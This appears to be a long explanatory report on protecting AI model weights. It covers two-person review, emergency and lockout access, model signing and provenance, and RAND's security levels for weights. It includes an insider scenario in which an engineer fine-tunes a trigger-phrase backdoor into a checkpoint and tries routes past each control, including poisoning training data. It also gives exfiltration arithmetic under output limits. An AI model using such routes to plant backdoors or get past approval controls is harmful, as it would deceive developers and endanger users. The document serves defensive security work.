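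Other exceptions can be just as dangerous. SLSA gives the example of a project that exempts documentation from review and defines documentation as any file ending in ".md". An attacker could then name a malicious program "help.md" and submit it without review. A machine learning team that exempted prompts or evaluation data because they "aren't code" would create a similar opening.

SLSA explicitly does not address two trusted people who collude, a change that looks harmless but isn't, or a reviewer who approves without reading. It suggests that organisations can ask for more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. Level 4 therefore provides good evidence that two people agreed to a change, but the official definition of two-person control requires more than that.

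### The administrative path

Google's controls on administrative access are called No Persons, or NoPe. On Borg, a member of a production role can read, change or delete the data the role owns and run code with its authority. Permanent membership is therefore risky, but engineers sometimes need these powers to repair services. Google handles this conflict with three main controls.

The first is multi-party authorization. An engineer who wants access must give a business justification, and another authorized person must approve the request. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must refer to an ongoing production emergency, so the approver can check whether the emergency exists.

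Under access on demand, engineers are eligible for a role instead of holding it permanently. They have none of the role's powers until someone approves a temporary grant, which typically lasts less than a day. An attacker who steals an engineer's account while no grant is active can request those powers but can't use them without approval.

Safe proxies are tools that run a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf, so the engineer never touches the service directly. Harmless commands, such as checking a service's memory use, can run without approval, while risky ones, such as deleting data, need a second person's approval. For a model server, a company could write a proxy that restarts the program and reports its health but has no command for copying files. Then even two people acting together could not take the model's weights through the proxy.

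A shell, the command line that administrators use to control a machine, is harder to restrict because it accepts almost any instruction. Google first tried logging shell commands and scanning them for malicious behaviour. It found such detection "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation", and then removed shell access to production for most staff. Teams with predictable tasks got narrow tools for them, while those with less predictable work got a proxy through which a colleague can approve individual commands. A few teams that work on low-level systems still have a shell, but they need another person's authorization to open it.

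Google also audits these requests and tries to remove the need for similar ones, usually by improving the automated tools. For foundational services, such as those that manage identity, grants are so rare that a security team examines every one. Google describes how the controls work but not how many improper requests they have stopped, so its account is better evidence that a large company can operate this way than of how much safer it becomes.

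### Emergencies and lockouts

A strict two-person rule would be dangerous if it kept engineers from restoring the service during an outage, so Google provides emergency access on both paths, with different safeguards for each.

On the supply chain path, a developer who submits a justification can set an emergency flag that makes Borg run code nobody has reviewed or built verifiably. Google says BAB then logs the job's details, with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. These steps create a record but don't stop the job from starting. On the administrative path, emergency shell access needs both a justification and another person's approval, and Google records the whole session.

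Google is stricter with foundational services, requiring another person's approval even in an emergency. AI developers should treat any service that can read weights the same way, because they may be able to reverse tampering after an alert but cannot undo a theft.

A lockout is a worse kind of emergency, in which the approval system itself has failed. If the identity service is down, for example, nobody can sign in to approve its repair. Google allows one person to open a shell alone only in a lockout. It generates the keys for this purpose through a separate, auditable process, keeps them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs a complete transcript whenever someone uses them. A company could narrow the exception further by keeping the hardware in a safe that takes two people to open.

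### Dual authorization in NIST's catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has a version of dual authorization for each path. Control AC-3(2) covers privileged commands and other actions that an organisation chooses. Any two authorised approvals satisfy this looser version.

CM-5(4), which covers changes to system components and information, is stricter. It requires two qualified people to approve and implement each change. Both are accountable for the change and must have the skills to determine whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. This restores most of the detection requirement that AC-3(2) leaves out. An organisation that applied CM-5(4) to weights would have to explain what skills a person needs to judge a new checkpoint, which is much harder than naming a second approver.

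Both controls leave the organisation to specify which commands or components they cover, so a company could apply them to its payroll system and leave out its models. NIST also warns about using dual authorization where public or environmental safety may need an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), allows an audited override under conditions the organisation defines in advance.

### Anthropic's two-party control

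Anthropic proposed this approach for AI developers in *Frontier Model Security* in July 2023. It called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems and wanted it on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production environments. Staff would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic said even new AI labs without the resources of a large enterprise could do this, and it proposed that governments make it a condition of their contracts.

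To secure the supply chain, Anthropic also wanted developers to combine two-party control with SLSA and NIST's framework for secure software development, so that every deployed model would have a chain of custody back to the company that made it. Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". The comparison seems right for storing, signing and releasing files, but it is less convincing for review. Google exempts the iterative development of machine learning code from human review before deployment.

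Anthropic reported what it had put in place in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These are stronger safeguards that the company adopted because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the following procedure for any employee who needs access to model weights:

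1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. They provide a justification.
3. A second party authorises the request at the time it is made.
4. The permission lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically.

The second party makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. Automatic expiry keeps old permissions from piling up. It also gives the security team fewer legitimate accesses to watch, so an unusual one should stand out more.

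The controls Anthropic described in 2025 are narrower than those it proposed in 2023. The two-party system covers access to weights. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, the company requires signed commits and additional reviews on "some changes", with Claude assisting in routine reviews. Anthropic said it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. The protections were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and what the company calls basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or those working for a state.

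Anthropic has since broadened its aims. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy keeps the Level 3 protections for its models and requires security to cover insider threats. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also lists deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft. If tampering is as serious as theft, writing weights needs a second approver as much as reading them does.

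### Approval by software and approval by signature

BAB and most code-hosting platforms enforce approval through software that consults a policy, so, as with any policy engine, an administrator who can edit the rules can get around them. SLSA describes how the administrator of a GitHub repository, acting alone, could switch off the review requirement, push a change and switch the requirement back on to hide what happened.

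SLSA addresses this by setting the rule for the whole organisation, so that a repository's administrator cannot change it. An administrator for the whole organisation could still change it, as could somebody at the hosting company with the right internal tools. Google requires review for changes to its BAB policies and puts additional manual controls on the systems that enforce them. Each layer reduces the number of people who can bypass the controls, but not to zero.

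Cryptographic signatures can also enforce approval. The machine that receives an artefact holds a list of public keys and checks the signatures itself, so nobody can create an approval by editing a setting on a server. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes a working system of this kind for Guix, a tool for distributing free software. The Guix repository contains a list of authorised developers' keys. A user's computer can check each commit against the list offline, even years later on an archived copy, so the user doesn't have to trust the server that supplied it. The check confirms that an authorised developer signed each commit, but it doesn't require a second developer's approval.

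Threshold approval adds the requirement that nobody acts alone. An organisation gives keys to *n* people, and the receiving machine accepts an artefact only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Under a 2-of-3 rule for releasing a model, for example, the release engineer, the head of evaluation and the head of security might each hold a private key on a hardware token, and the serving machines would hold the three matching public keys.

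1. The release engineer computes the hash of the new checkpoint and signs a statement that this hash is release 14.
2. The head of evaluation computes the hash of the file that her team tested, confirms that it is the same, and signs the same statement.
3. A serving machine downloads the checkpoint and computes its hash. It verifies the signatures, confirms that they come from two different keys on its list, and loads the model.

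The machine rejects a release that has only one signature. An administrator of the model registry can delete the release or hold it back, but cannot produce the missing signature. Without the release number, an attacker could serve an old checkpoint with a known weakness and present its genuine signatures. If one of the three people loses a token or goes on holiday, the other two can still release models. However, three different pairs could collude, compared with only one under a 2-of-2 rule.

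Google Cloud's commercial version of Binary Authorization falls between the two approaches. As Lees and Chuvakin describe it, a policy can require separate signed attestations from the build system, the vulnerability scanner and the testing team. An attacker who takes over the scanner still lacks the other signatures. But somebody who controls the policy could presumably shorten the list of required signatures. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the signers and the attestations in three separate projects, which makes it easier to give them different administrators.

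An engineer who can alter the program on the serving machine can bypass cryptographic approval by removing the signature check or adding a key to the list. The program and the list therefore need the protection of reviewed builds and, ideally, hardware that attests to what is running. Signatures also don't keep weights secret. An organisation could keep them secret by encrypting them and splitting the decryption key with Shamir's method, so that two holders have to combine their shares. But once they do, the whole key is in one machine's memory, and every server restart would need both holders again. Threshold approval is probably best kept for releases and policy changes.

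### One engineer and an altered checkpoint

Suppose an engineer wants to put a sabotaged model into production. She has fine-tuned the current release on a few hundred examples so that it misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase, and has saved the result as a new checkpoint. Her company uses all of the controls described above, and its reviewed configuration also names the approved checkpoint by its hash.

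That last detail is essential because BAB checks the container and its settings, but the weights are usually in a separate file that the program loads after it starts. If the program were configured to load whichever file in a folder was newest, anyone who could write to that folder could change the model without changing anything BAB checks.

| Route | What stops her |
|---|---|
| She pushes a configuration change with the new hash straight to the protected branch | Two-party review. The repository rejects a change that only one trusted person has agreed to. |
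| She approves the change from a second account or a bot | The rule that approvals must come from different humans. It works only if the company knows who controls each account. |
| She gets approval for a harmless change, then substitutes her hash | The final-revision rule. Her edit cancels the approval. |
| She launches a serving job from her own branch, with her hash in the settings | BAB. The controller withholds the certificate and the job doesn't start. |
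| She overwrites the approved file in the registry | Access on demand, because she has no standing permission to write there. If she gets past it, the hash no longer matches and the serving machine rejects the file. |
| She signs in to a serving machine and replaces the file or the program there | Shell restrictions and safe proxies. She needs a colleague's approval to open a shell or run a risky command. |
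| She edits the deployment policy or the list of signing keys | Review of policy changes, or the 2-of-3 rule, under which she has one signature at most. |
| She uses the emergency flag | Nothing, at first, unless the company requires a second approver for this service. The security team receives an alert and can restore the old model. |
| She uses the offline lockout keys | Physical control of the hardware. If she gets hold of it, the session transcript is the main safeguard left. |

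She could also submit the new hash through the normal process, describe it as a routine update and request a review. Her colleague sees one long string of characters replace another, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Both signatures are genuine, so the job gets its certificate.

Or she could slip her examples into the data for the next official training run. The company's own pipeline would then produce the altered checkpoint and record its hash, and she would not need to take part in the release.

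## The view that weights and data must carry proof of origin

The engineer's colleague approved the altered checkpoint because he could see only that one hash had replaced another. He couldn't tell whether the file came from the company's official training run or from her own experiment. Supporters of signing and provenance want every dataset and set of weights to come with signed evidence of its origin, which a machine checks before using the file.

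*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for requiring proof of origin and describes Google's own approach. An access rule protects a place, such as a registry, and stops applying once a file leaves it. Models often move between teams. Google (2025) describes a typical application in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into a product, sometimes at different companies. A signature and a provenance record can travel with the model, so each recipient can check it without trusting the storage it came from.

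The same check also detects tampering by people who have legitimate access to the storage. Google wants to check each of its models against the expected signing keys so that an insider cannot overwrite the weights undetected. *Sentry* cites a case in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged internal models.

Provenance also helps after something goes wrong. When a flaw emerged in Log4j, a widely used logging library, companies had to search their software for it, sometimes through a dozen layers of dependencies. A company that finds a poisoned dataset must similarly search for the models it affected. With good provenance, it can list every model trained on that dataset and every model fine-tuned from those. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, because it holds even if nobody could have spotted the poison beforehand.

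### Signing a model step by step

Ordinary signing tools suit a single program file, but a model is usually a folder of many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs a project that adapts signing to models. It released the first stable version of its software in April 2025. Two months later it published its signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure in more detail:

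1. **Hash each file.** The signing program hashes the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers for the model) and anything else in the folder. It can work on many files at once and split very large ones into portions.
2. **Build a manifest.** The program lists every file with its hash. It puts the list into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
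3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole list. It goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. **Record the signature in a public log.** This is part of the project's default method. Organisations that use their own keys and certificates can skip it.
5. **Verify before loading.** The recipient's machine checks that the signature is valid and belongs to somebody the recipient trusts. It then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the whole model.

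Signing the folder as a unit protects files that an attacker might otherwise change unnoticed, such as the templates and metadata in *Conjunctive Poisoning*. However, an attacker who uploads an altered package can also sign it, and that signature would be valid, so the recipient has to check who signed it.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and verifying the signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the weights into memory. If a company signs only at publication, someone could alter the model between training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version.

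Long training jobs have a similar gap at every checkpoint. An attacker could corrupt a saved checkpoint, then wait for the job to stop and resume from the bad copy. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore prefer to sign every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines. In 2024 their software left checkpoint signing off by default because signing large files can slow the job down.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

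Signing a model is easier than looking after the private key for years. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has let developers sign uploads with a long-lived key, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, which they attribute to the work of managing keys and to slower uploads.

Sigstore, a free set of signing services, avoids the problem by using each key for only a few minutes. When a training job finishes, for example, it first gets a token from an identity provider, such as the company's login system, confirming which job it is. The signing program then creates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs a challenge to prove that it holds the matching private key.

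Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity. According to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes. The program signs the manifest within that time and never writes the private key to disk. It then stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

A recipient can still check the model after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The recipient also tells the verification program which identity to expect, such as the company's training service. Otherwise, the program would accept a bad model signed by anyone with an email address, which is enough to get a genuine certificate.

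A public log lets a company notice a signature it didn't intend, but only if somebody is watching the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore somewhat overstates the protection when it argues that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. Sigstore's *Security model* more carefully says that if an attacker takes over an identity or the identity provider, Fulcio might issue certificates to the attacker, and the public record of certificates makes this detectable. For weights that could do damage within minutes of release, a company would want a second signature beforehand, as in the 2-of-3 rule.

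Developers may also dislike announcing each internal checkpoint in a public log, even though the log doesn't contain the weights. OMS lets them run a private Sigstore instead, but outsiders can't monitor its log, and the company's own administrators control it.

### A provenance attestation and a release policy

A signature on a manifest supports what CoSAI calls an integrity claim, which is that a particular identity vouches for the exact files listed. A provenance claim adds how the signer made the model and from what, while a property claim might record a test score. In each case, the recipient first decides whose claims to believe, and trusts a signer less if a claim proves false. The prospect of losing trust is a better deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect than for an insider who needs to succeed only once.

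The engineer's employer could require a provenance attestation like this invented one for release 14:

| Entry | Value | What the release policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 7c1e… | The file offered for release has this hash |
| Base model | Release 13, hash 91d4… | Release 13 has a valid attestation of its own |
| Datasets | Conversations v12, hash 3fa0…; preferences v5, hash b82c… | Both hashes are on the list of approved datasets |
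| Code | Revision e47a… | The revision is on a protected branch, where two people agreed to every change |
| Training job | Job 88213, container image 5d19… | The official cluster ran the job with an approved image |
| Signer | The training service | The signature comes from that service and not from a person |

The engineer fine-tuned her sabotaged checkpoint outside the official pipeline, so it has no attestation from the training service and the policy engine rejects the release. If she attached the genuine attestation for release 14 to her own file, the hash of her weights wouldn't match it. If she adds 300 examples to the conversations that the data team has already approved, the dataset's hash changes and the release fails again.

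Her colleague can also review the change. He sees that the code is the same as last time and one dataset has gone from version 11 to version 12, instead of seeing two meaningless hashes. He can then ask what changed in the data and who changed it.

But if the engineer had slipped the 300 examples into version 12 before the data team approved it, every entry in the attestation would be true and the release would go through. The list of approved datasets also needs the same protection as the deployment policy.

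The company must also make sure that the attestation is complete. A researcher who writes it by hand can leave out a dataset. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the information automatically:

- The software libraries that load data and save checkpoints can record each use. They miss anything a job reads by another route.
- Storage logs cover every file access, but it is often hard to work out which model a given access belonged to.
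- A sandbox can restrict a job to the inputs it has declared and record each one. This gives the most reliable record, but the company has to make every team use it.

Google's build system isolates a job from the person who started it, but this is hard to do for training, which takes a long time and relies on special hardware. When Google published the paper, it was still adopting signed provenance for its own models and exploring whether it could use its storage logs to fill the gaps.

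### Why data are harder than code

Datasets are far larger than code, and the tools for versioning them are less mature. Engineers clean, copy and extend a dataset, often without giving it a new version number, so "Conversations v12" could refer to different data on Monday and Friday. Recording a hash removes the ambiguity, but the dataset then needs a new approval after every correction. Chaudhuri and colleagues doubt that people can review data with high confidence after every change.

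A training set also tends to have many sources, which complicates signing. If a company mixes data from 50 suppliers, a single signature from the company can't show that each supplier's part arrived intact. The same records can produce different hashes if somebody sorts them differently or saves them in another format, so signers first need a standard form for the data. Google has considered Croissant, a format for describing datasets, for this purpose.

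Some datasets are never finished. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention anonymised search logs, which keep growing as people use the service. Even a finished dataset may change during training, because many training libraries let engineers add data or code to a running job. An attestation that lists only the job's initial inputs could then be wrong by the time the job finishes.

Google's paper is inconsistent about how well its methods address the risks it discusses. It states that Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA address nearly all of them and that cataloguing data addresses the rest, but later says that data provenance does not yet convey the data's integrity. Google's catalogue recorded a hash for each dataset, but the company was still investigating how to sign them.

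### Checking one record with a hash tree

Chaudhuri and colleagues also leave open how much detail to record. An attestation could contain only the dataset's address, which is compact but proves little. It could instead commit to every record, which would let an auditor later check whether a particular example was in the set. A plain list of hashes would be unwieldy for a large dataset, since a billion records at 32 bytes per hash would take up 32 gigabytes.

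A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces the commitment to one hash. If a dataset is split into eight shards, a program hashes each shard, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair to get four hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The curator signs only the root.

To check shard 3, a recipient needs the shard itself and three other hashes:

1. Hash shard 3, and combine the result with the hash of shard 4.
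2. Combine that with the joint hash of shards 1 and 2.
3. Combine that with the joint hash of shards 5 to 8.
4. Compare the result with the signed root.

If shard 3 has changed, the root hash the recipient computes won't match the signed one. The recipient can check this without downloading or hashing the other seven shards. The number of extra hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces, so checking one record in a tree of a billion takes only 30, or 960 bytes. If a curator corrects a record, the program recalculates only the hashes between that record and the root, and the curator signs the new root.

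### Atlas: provenance collected inside the pipeline

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, tried to build a pipeline that records its own provenance. They were mainly concerned with companies that rent training machines from a provider they cannot fully trust. Atlas runs a small program, the attestation client, beside each stage. The client hashes the stage's inputs and outputs and monitors what happens in between. The stage runs under confidential computing, which isolates it from the provider's staff and uses the hardware to attest to the software in use.

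At the end of each stage, the client signs a record of the inputs, outputs and process. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so the records form a chain from the data to the finished model. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Sigstore's log, along with the known-good hashes for approved artefacts.

Before the next stage accepts a model, a verification service checks that the right party signed it and that its hash is on the approved list. It then checks that the previous stage ran as expected and follows the provenance chain back as far as the policy requires. With these checks, the company doesn't have to rely on what a researcher remembered to declare.

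The team tested Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and the other adapted BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, using base models of about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, and most of the BERT pipeline's overhead came from writing the records. Verification time rose in proportion to model size, but caching earlier results cut it by up to half.

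Those figures are encouraging, but Spoczynski and colleagues call them preliminary. They did not train a model from scratch, and they left support for training across many machines for later. The hardware protection came from Intel processors, while large models train mostly on GPUs, where attestation was less developed. In the security evaluation, they reason about how Atlas would handle each threat but report no attempt to break the prototype. Atlas also requires trust in whoever runs the log and the verification service, so an administrator who could alter the list of good hashes might still let a bad model through.

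### Sentry: checking artefacts on the GPU

Sentry addresses the practical difficulty of verifying a model every time a machine loads it. Standard tools hash files on the main processor, one block after another. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. At that rate, 800 gigabytes of weights would take about 40 minutes, and engineers trying to fix an outage would be tempted to skip the check. Some newer systems also load weights directly from storage into the GPU, bypassing the main processor, where these tools run.

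*Sentry* instead hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results in a hash tree. The best version reads the weights in place. For GPT2-XL, this needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for a version that first copied the model into one continuous block.

On an NVIDIA workstation card, the best version was between 11 and 269 times faster than the standard method. The largest gain came with SHA3, a hash function that ran slowly on the CPU. The gain with the more common SHA-256, which ordinary CPUs have special instructions to speed up, was at most 30 times on that card and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took about nine milliseconds.

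For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which suits training better than a tree does. Training programs shuffle their data, so a batch may contain records from several suppliers in random order. Sentry turns each record into 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535 and adds them to a running total for that record's supplier, discarding anything carried over. Addition gives the same answer in any order. If two sets of records *A* and *B* don't overlap, then

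H(*A* ∪ *B*) = H(*A*) + H(*B*),

and the curator can add or remove a record with one addition or subtraction. After a full pass through the data, Sentry compares each total with the one the supplier signed.

The tests used 50,000 small images from the CIFAR10 dataset and 40,000 text samples from HellaSwag. With small batches, authentication took 13% of data-processing time for the images and 5% for the text, compared with 41% and 76% with the standard method. Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 raised authentication time by only 15%.

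One weakness is that the comparison comes at the end of the pass. By the time it fails, the model has already trained on the altered data, and the company has to throw away that work or return to an earlier checkpoint. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory, which fits badly with the agencies' advice to keep keys in hardware that never releases them. The largest model tested was very small by current standards. The method should suit bigger models, since they have more blocks to hash in parallel, but the paper doesn't test one that has to be split across many GPUs.

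### How widely vendors and hubs sign models in 2026

Two large vendors routinely sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the site marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says signing takes place just before publication and gives Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. A customer can use that model's signature to check that they have the file NVIDIA published, but not that NVIDIA published exactly what Meta trained.

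IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that the company signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. In November 2026, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still called signing an experimental feature. IBM used Sigstore for Granite 4.2 and earlier versions, but from Granite 5.0 it has used a conventional certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. The switch, which IBM doesn't explain, suggests that Sigstore's default method hasn't satisfied everyone who tried it.

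The hubs where most people get open models have moved more slowly. Google's Kaggle tried automatically signing each model at upload, under the uploader's account, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype and an experiment. The design is convenient because developers don't have to do anything, but it gives the hub a great deal of power, since the hub both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature. An attacker who controlled the hub could sign as any of its users. CoSAI's claim that model signing means the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model "is completely eliminated" therefore can't be right for hubs that sign on their users' behalf.

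Hugging Face relies mainly on scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists scans for malware, leaked passwords and pickle files, which can run hidden code when opened. According to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), automated build systems have been able to publish models since June 2026 by proving their identity each time instead of using a stored password. This is a useful zero-trust measure, but the announcement doesn't mention signing the model itself.

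Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on any major hub. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. An attestation can hardly list hashes for datasets that the developer won't name. Companies that keep their weights secret may sign them internally, but public hubs don't show how many do.

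### What a valid signature leaves unproved

People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model onto a smaller machine, someone quantizes it, storing each weight with less precision. On Hugging Face, volunteers with no connection to the original developer often do this, and Hugging Face (2026) notes that they now influence much of what ordinary users can run. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. The volunteer can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had put a backdoor in the file.

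The remedy they propose is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models in August 2026, and none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record. The file format has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. This matters because compilers can round certain calculations differently, which changes some of the stored weights.

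The problem looks fixable. In a trial on eight files from four repositories, researchers could reproduce one file exactly from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, the compiler's rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they could reproduce seven of the eight on standard PC processors. Turning off the variable rounding had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested.

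A company could use the same method on its own conversions by fixing the settings and having two engineers run the conversion on separate machines. If the hashes match, neither engineer altered the weights during conversion, and neither had to understand the weights to check this. Few other changes to weights are this easy for a second person to verify. But the check won't detect a backdoor in the original weights, because both engineers will reproduce it.

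A valid signature doesn't show that the data were clean, as the 300 approved examples illustrate, or that the model behaves well. CoSAI accepts that performance, fairness and robustness depend on the training process and the data. Developers can also sign test results, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running the tests on protected hardware so that users don't have to rely only on the evaluator's word. This would make scores hard to fake, but a backdoored model could still score well.

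Finally, signing depends on the security of the machines that do it. Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure when it promises that users can trust a signed model. An attacker who controls the training service can alter the weights before the service hashes them, and the service will then sign the altered model with its genuine identity.

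## The view that approvals are too weak against the strongest attackers

An approval stops being useful once an attacker controls the people who give it or their laptops, just as a signature does once an attacker controls the machine that signs. Few criminals can do this, but a well-funded intelligence service might. On this view, a company needs zero trust and multi-party authorization early on, and then has to make its weights hard to copy even for people with valid, approved access.

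The fullest case for this view is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in May 2024. Sella Nevo and five co-authors drew mainly on interviews with just over 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report covers theft but not tampering, so a company could score well on its security scale and still train on poisoned data.

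### How one attacker can collect two approvals

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve any change to the program that serves its model weights. An attacker who has taken over two engineers' laptops can propose a change from one, approve it from the other, and copy the weights overnight. The log would show approvals from two different people.

For companies facing state attackers, RAND therefore recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of such a change, so that other staff can see it and object. It also recommends guards and digital checks to stop any individual or pair from physically reaching the machines without further approval.

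The experts also estimated how likely one operation would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. Four of the methods bear directly on approvals:

| Method | Criminal groups and insiders | Leading states, standard operation | Leading states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
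| Exploiting a flaw in the access control software | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

These estimates are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They also assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. A company can't use them to predict how often its own two-person rule would fail, but they suggest that a state has several ways past the rule, and two of the four don't require corrupting anyone.

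Recruiting an employee may also be easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. An engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might believe he is helping a campaign for openness.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and is meant to protect against a stronger class of attacker. Each level also requires a minimum stage on CISA's zero trust scale.

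| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Zero trust stage | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Traditional | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Initial | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Advanced | 2 |
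| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Optimal | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Nothing beyond Optimal | 8 |

An independent layer is one that the security team believes would hold even if every other layer failed. Defending against stronger attackers takes more of these layers because such attackers know of more unreported software flaws.

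The zero trust scale ends with the Optimal stage at SL4, and the extra protection at SL5 comes from isolation, special hardware, vetting and guards. RAND also describes SL5, its top level, more cautiously than the others, saying that a system there "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL4 can "likely" do so.

The levels are meant for calibration and are not a formal standard. A company can use them to see whether its protection falls well short of what experts would expect against a given attacker, but nobody has shown by experiment that stopping a state attacker takes, say, four layers rather than three.

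### Two-person control at SL3

Insiders first count as attackers at SL3, and this is where RAND brings in two-person control:

- At least two people approve each update to sensitive code, with no way around the rule. That excludes a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, and software flaws that let somebody skip the check. The emergency flag that Google allows for ordinary services would break this rule.
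- Several people approve each full copy of the weights, for example when the company sets up a new data centre. One of them must be a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. They also fix the number of copies in advance.
- At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights under an output limit. At most 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies.
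- Nobody has permanent access, and no outside service has any access. Security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead.

The caps reduce the number of people whom an attacker could usefully bribe or impersonate. Some of the experts said weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or too harmful to research.

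Even authorised people should never get direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. This is the most important SL3 rule, and it has little to do with approval. Authorised people should instead work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND describes three kinds of interface.

One kind offers only functions that the security team has checked. Checking them is hard because even a function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if a short program calls it billions of times. A function that lets engineers choose their own loss, the number that measures a model's errors during training, can leak in the same way. An engineer could define the loss as the value of one weight, and the system would return it.

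Another kind lets researchers run any code but limits how much output they can take away. The most flexible kind is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot bring in a phone or take out a disk. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fails all three tests, because it gives its user the full weights.

### The arithmetic of output limits

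Output limits, also called egress limits, cap how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, gives the basic reason they work. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it, whatever method they used. The same limit therefore works against a bribed researcher, a stolen account and an undiscovered software flaw.

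The time a theft takes is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the rate at which data can leave. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code but returns at most 400 KB an hour. That is about 65,000 English words, several times what a person can read. For a model of 1 TB, the sum is

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2,500,000 hours,

or about 285 years.

Some researchers need more output than this, so RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month to use as they wish and setting a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts. A lone dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to leak 1 TB. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 GB a month and leak 1 TB in 20 months.

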